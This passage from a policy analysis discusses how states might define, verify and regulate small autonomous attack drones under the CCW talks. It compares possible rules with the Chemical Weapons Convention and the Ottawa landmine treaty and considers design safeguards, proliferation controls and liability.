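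The experts will start from a set of elements that they adopted on 4 September and that the Review Conference endorsed. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude attacks in which the people who plan or carry them out choose the specific target and the timing.

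According to a United Nations transcript of that day's session, the chair took this definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. On that reading, a system still counts as autonomous if people specify only a category of targets and the system chooses among them.

On this reading, a drone that guides itself over the last leg of its flight does not meet the definition if its pilot marked a particular truck as the target. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia probably do, since their software reportedly searched for types of object, such as propane tanks. Russia could reply that its crews chose the petrol station and the software only refined the aim.

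Drones that detect likely targets and wait for a pilot's approval are harder to classify. A programmer can remove the approval step, so a broad reading of "capable" might cover every drone of this type. Under a narrow reading, classification would depend only on the software installed at the time, so the same drone could meet the definition on one flight and not on the next.

The elements also call for a responsible human chain of command and suitable limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale. A small attack drone may fly for only 20 minutes, so it meets the limit on duration almost automatically. The limits on targets and area would matter more, especially for a drone that searches a long stretch of road.

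Operators should also be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Nobody could have called off the Zaporizhzhia drones, because they had no antennas. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have accepted a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism instead, so a timer might have been enough.

### Hardware and transfers in the text

The 2025 draft contained no limits on processors, training compute or components, and the chair's summary of the final elements mentions none. The draft had one provision on proliferation, under which states were to "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures.

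That provision almost certainly became paragraph 34 of the later draft, which the chair deleted on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records his reasons. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties they already had. Austria regretted losing a paragraph that covered manufacturing, and Brazil also regretted the deletion. Armenia said it would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk of diversion.

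The deleted provision would have done little to stop sales of small drones. It applied only to weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and an army can lawfully use almost any drone against a tank in an empty field. Still, later negotiators could have strengthened it. The CCW also has a precedent in its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans transfers of those weapons to anyone.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers exports of several classes of finished weapon, including missiles and combat aircraft. It covers parts only if the exporter ships them in a form that lets the buyer assemble the weapon, so it would not cover a shipment of Jetson modules alone. Neither Russia nor the United States is a party to the treaty.

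### The Red Cross, the military powers and the states seeking a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding limits that go beyond existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC argues that such weapons would be very likely to hit civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that armed groups could acquire or modify them, and that police forces might use them.

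For other targets, the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The law also lets armies attack a civilian object while the enemy is using it for military purposes, but that use can end before the weapon arrives, for example if a bus that was carrying soldiers goes back to carrying civilians.

These two rules would be much clearer than the agreed elements. The first would prohibit the drones that Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine sent to kill anyone they found. The second would prohibit an autonomous strike on a petrol station, even one supplying an army. Neither rule mentions a processor, and a commander could understand both without knowing how the software works.

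Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and wants each state to decide how humans control its weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. The United States made a similar point in November and added that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed, without waiting for ratification.

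The American argument about flexibility is reasonable in principle, since small processors have improved greatly in three years. But the US timetable would have produced a first version only at the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. The claim about harm could also be true, because an accurate drone may need less explosive than an artillery barrage, but nobody has published the hit and error rates needed to test it for drones that select their own targets.

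China told the September meeting that it supported developing rules by consensus. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising the technology. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, said the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Britain wanted the talks to stay within the CCW, while France was willing to negotiate an instrument.

Support for negotiations has grown. In November 2025, a *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland listed 44 sponsors, including Germany, Italy and Pakistan. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considers the September text weaker than the progress made in the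 talks, but good enough as a starting point.

These states could bypass the consensus rule. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. They could also go to the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

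### Verifying a drone's autonomy

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds only when the rule is clear, compliance can be checked, few countries are involved and those countries want the limit. Countries are more likely to want a limit when the weapon seems horrific or destabilising and has little military value.

Small autonomous drones do badly on most of these conditions. Armies value them because they work under jamming. A ban on targeting people would be clear, but a duty to exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" leaves much to interpretation. Relatively few countries build attack drones in very large numbers, but Russia is one of them and opposes new rules. Checking compliance may be the hardest condition to meet, because a software update can turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one.

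Lamberth and Scharre list inspections of weapons and the places that make them as one option. An inspector could confirm that a drone requires approval before it attacks, but its crew could install different software an hour later. A small detector such as YOLO26n takes up about 2.4 megabytes at 8 bits per parameter, roughly the size of a phone photograph. Ukraine can build up to 200,000 FPV drones a month, so checking one in a thousand would mean up to 200 inspections a month, and each result would be valid only until the next software update.

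Drones could instead run only software that an international body has approved and signed. This is technically possible, since Jetson modules already support secure boot. But an army at war would have to wait for outsiders to approve each update, and some drone firmware in this war has changed every few weeks. Inspectors would also learn how the software recognises targets, and an enemy could use that information to fool the software. Türkiye has stated on record that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data.

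Another option is to limit physical features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size. Governments worried about small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones. Inspectors could enforce that rule fairly easily, but Ukraine, which depends on such drones for its defence, would not agree to it, and neither would Russia.

A narrower rule might require every armed drone with a camera to carry a working radio or fibre-optic link. Missing antennas were among the best clues in Zaporizhzhia, but if a rule required antennas, a manufacturer could add one for a few dollars and never use it. Even a working link would not prove that a person had chosen the target.

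Restricting computing hardware, an option Lamberth and Scharre raise, would work best against military AI that needs a large data centre. It would not stop anyone from training a small detector on a gaming PC.

Investigators have a better chance after an attack, when they can examine the wreckage alongside radio recordings and any software they recover. But this depends on the attacker making mistakes. Ukrainian officials say they could read the code on the Zaporizhzhia drones, but Russia could encrypt the storage on the next model or make it erase itself on landing.

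### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best example of inspection in an industry that serves mostly civilian customers. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also used to make common plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare its production, and inspectors can visit if it makes more than 200 tonnes. The convention has 193 parties. By July 2023, those that had declared chemical weapons had destroyed all of them, more than 72,000 tonnes in total.

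The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Governments could apply the same test to processors, for example by asking why a company that sells no robots wants 10,000 processor modules.

The comparison fails for software because quantity matters much less. A programmer with one copy of a detector can equip any number of drones, whereas a laboratory that makes a few grams of phosgene cannot supply an army. Inspectors can also identify a chemical by sampling the tank, but a detector trained to find trucks looks the same whether its owner wants to count them or destroy them. Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because the convention restricts trade with countries that stay outside it.

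States that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention have broken it. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and in 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. But the convention's agency can investigate, and since 2018 it has also been able to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It found Syria's air force responsible for several attacks, and the other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. No comparable body exists for autonomous weapons, so the main investigator of Russian drones is Ukraine, which is a party to the war.

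### Landmines

Anti-personnel landmines resemble cheap drones more closely. Some cost as little as $3, many countries could make them, and a mine explodes without anyone choosing the victim. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate one outside the CCW, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

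The Ottawa treaty has no routine inspections by an international body. Its parties report on their own stockpiles, and campaigners and journalists look for violations. The parties have still destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of countries that make anti-personnel mines has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. The United States never joined but hardly used such mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. A treaty can therefore reduce the use of a cheap weapon even if the great powers do not sign it, and it can influence some countries that stay outside.

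The ICRC's proposed ban closely follows the Ottawa treaty's definition of a mine. It would cover autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording helps make the rule clear because the rule depends on what sets off the attack.

However, a government that gives up mines can invite observers to watch it destroy its stockpile. An army that gave up onboard target selection would keep its drones and delete the targeting software, which it could restore the next day. Mines had also lost much of their value to rich armies by the 1990s, while autonomous drones are becoming more useful. Campaigners against mines could point to thousands of civilians injured long after wars had ended, but the public record of people harmed by autonomous drones is short.

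The treaty has also weakened as the danger of war has grown. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation. A government that gives up its ban on mines because it fears invasion may well give up a ban on autonomous drones too, since it could bring back the drones much faster than mines.

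### Designs that separate the computer from the charge

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed physically separating a remotely piloted weapon's onboard processor from its firing circuit, which sets off the charge. The pilot's command would reach the firing circuit by a separate route, so new software alone could not enable the weapon to fire without that command.

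The design would suit a drone that drops grenades, because releasing one is a distinct action. It would suit an FPV drone that explodes on contact less well, because steering into a target amounts to firing. The pilot would have to arm the fuse with a separate signal, which would have to get through the jamming near the target.

An engineer could deal with the jamming by letting the pilot arm the fuse earlier, for a limited time. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds. It would need 36 seconds to reach a target one kilometre away, the distance at which the Ukrainian ZIR module reportedly detects vehicles. The longer the fuse stays armed, the greater the chance that the software will steer the drone towards something else.

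An army that wanted autonomy could bypass the separation with a short piece of wire, but a team dismantling an unexploded drone could find the wire even if the software was encrypted. The separation would also restrain buyers who lack the skill to rebuild an imported drone. Exporting governments could require it as a condition of sale, and armies could write it into their own contracts. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a briefing on this second approach, in which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examines how procurement can put legal duties into practice.

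Russell also calls for measures against proliferation. Drone and component makers could question and report suspicious orders, as the chemical industry does. This would probably work best against armed groups, which often depend on commercial drones and have no state factories. It would do less against Russia, which has front companies and willing Chinese suppliers.

In the 2025 position paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues propose separate rules for autonomous weapons that use modern AI. They argue that these weapons bring particular risks, including unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar places, and that existing definitions group them with older autonomous systems. They propose a definition based on behaviour and want AI researchers involved at every stage of regulation.

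Their concern about unfamiliar places matches a known weakness of small detectors. Engineers could test for this weakness by trying a detector on terrain, weather and vehicles absent from its training data. Such a test would be more useful than a limit on the weapon's TOPS, but an army would have to let outsiders run it or take its enemy's word for the results. Passing would also not make a weapon lawful, because a weapon that reliably detects people could still attack a soldier who is surrendering.

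### Whether rules still matter once the technology has spread

There is a strong argument that governments are too late to stop autonomous drones from spreading. The detectors are free to download, several countries sell suitable processors, and Russia and Ukraine have trained thousands of people to build and fly drones. Many of them will look for other work after the war. An army that expects its enemy to use autonomous drones also has little reason to give up its own, particularly if it cannot check whether the enemy has done the same.

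This argument shows that no treaty can remove the ability to build such drones, but it is weaker evidence of how often governments will use them, against whom, and whether they will sell them. Very few of the many countries that could make nerve agents do so. The 1925 treaty against using poison gas had no inspectors, yet Britain and Germany, which both held large stocks in the Second World War, did not use it on each other's forces, largely because each feared retaliation.

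Fear of retaliation is a weaker restraint on drones, because Russia and Ukraine already attack each other with them every day. Reputation may have more effect, at least on governments that depend on allies. Ukraine still officially denies fielding weapons that select their own targets, despite its former defence minister's account of test strikes. A government that expected no damage to its reputation would have less reason to deny using them. Russia seems to care less about its reputation, but its Chinese and other foreign suppliers might respond to a clear ban if their own governments had signed it.

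Liability has been the weakest of the three restraints so far. In the Texas case, the plaintiffs could not connect particular chip makers' conduct to the attacks that injured them. It should be easier to connect an attack to the army that launched it. Under the agreed elements, responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine, and the ICRC wants targeting functions to be traceable. That could mean keeping a protected record of the software version, the permitted targets, the search area and the officer who approved the launch.

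Such a record would show what a commander had set the drone to attack, which matters more in court than the speed of its processor. Russia would be unlikely to share its records with foreign investigators, and a drone that explodes may destroy its own copy. But the recovered Zaporizhzhia computers reportedly contained a list of target types. If an outside laboratory authenticated that list, prosecutors could use it as evidence that people had set the software to look for propane tanks in a city, but they would still have to identify who gave the order.
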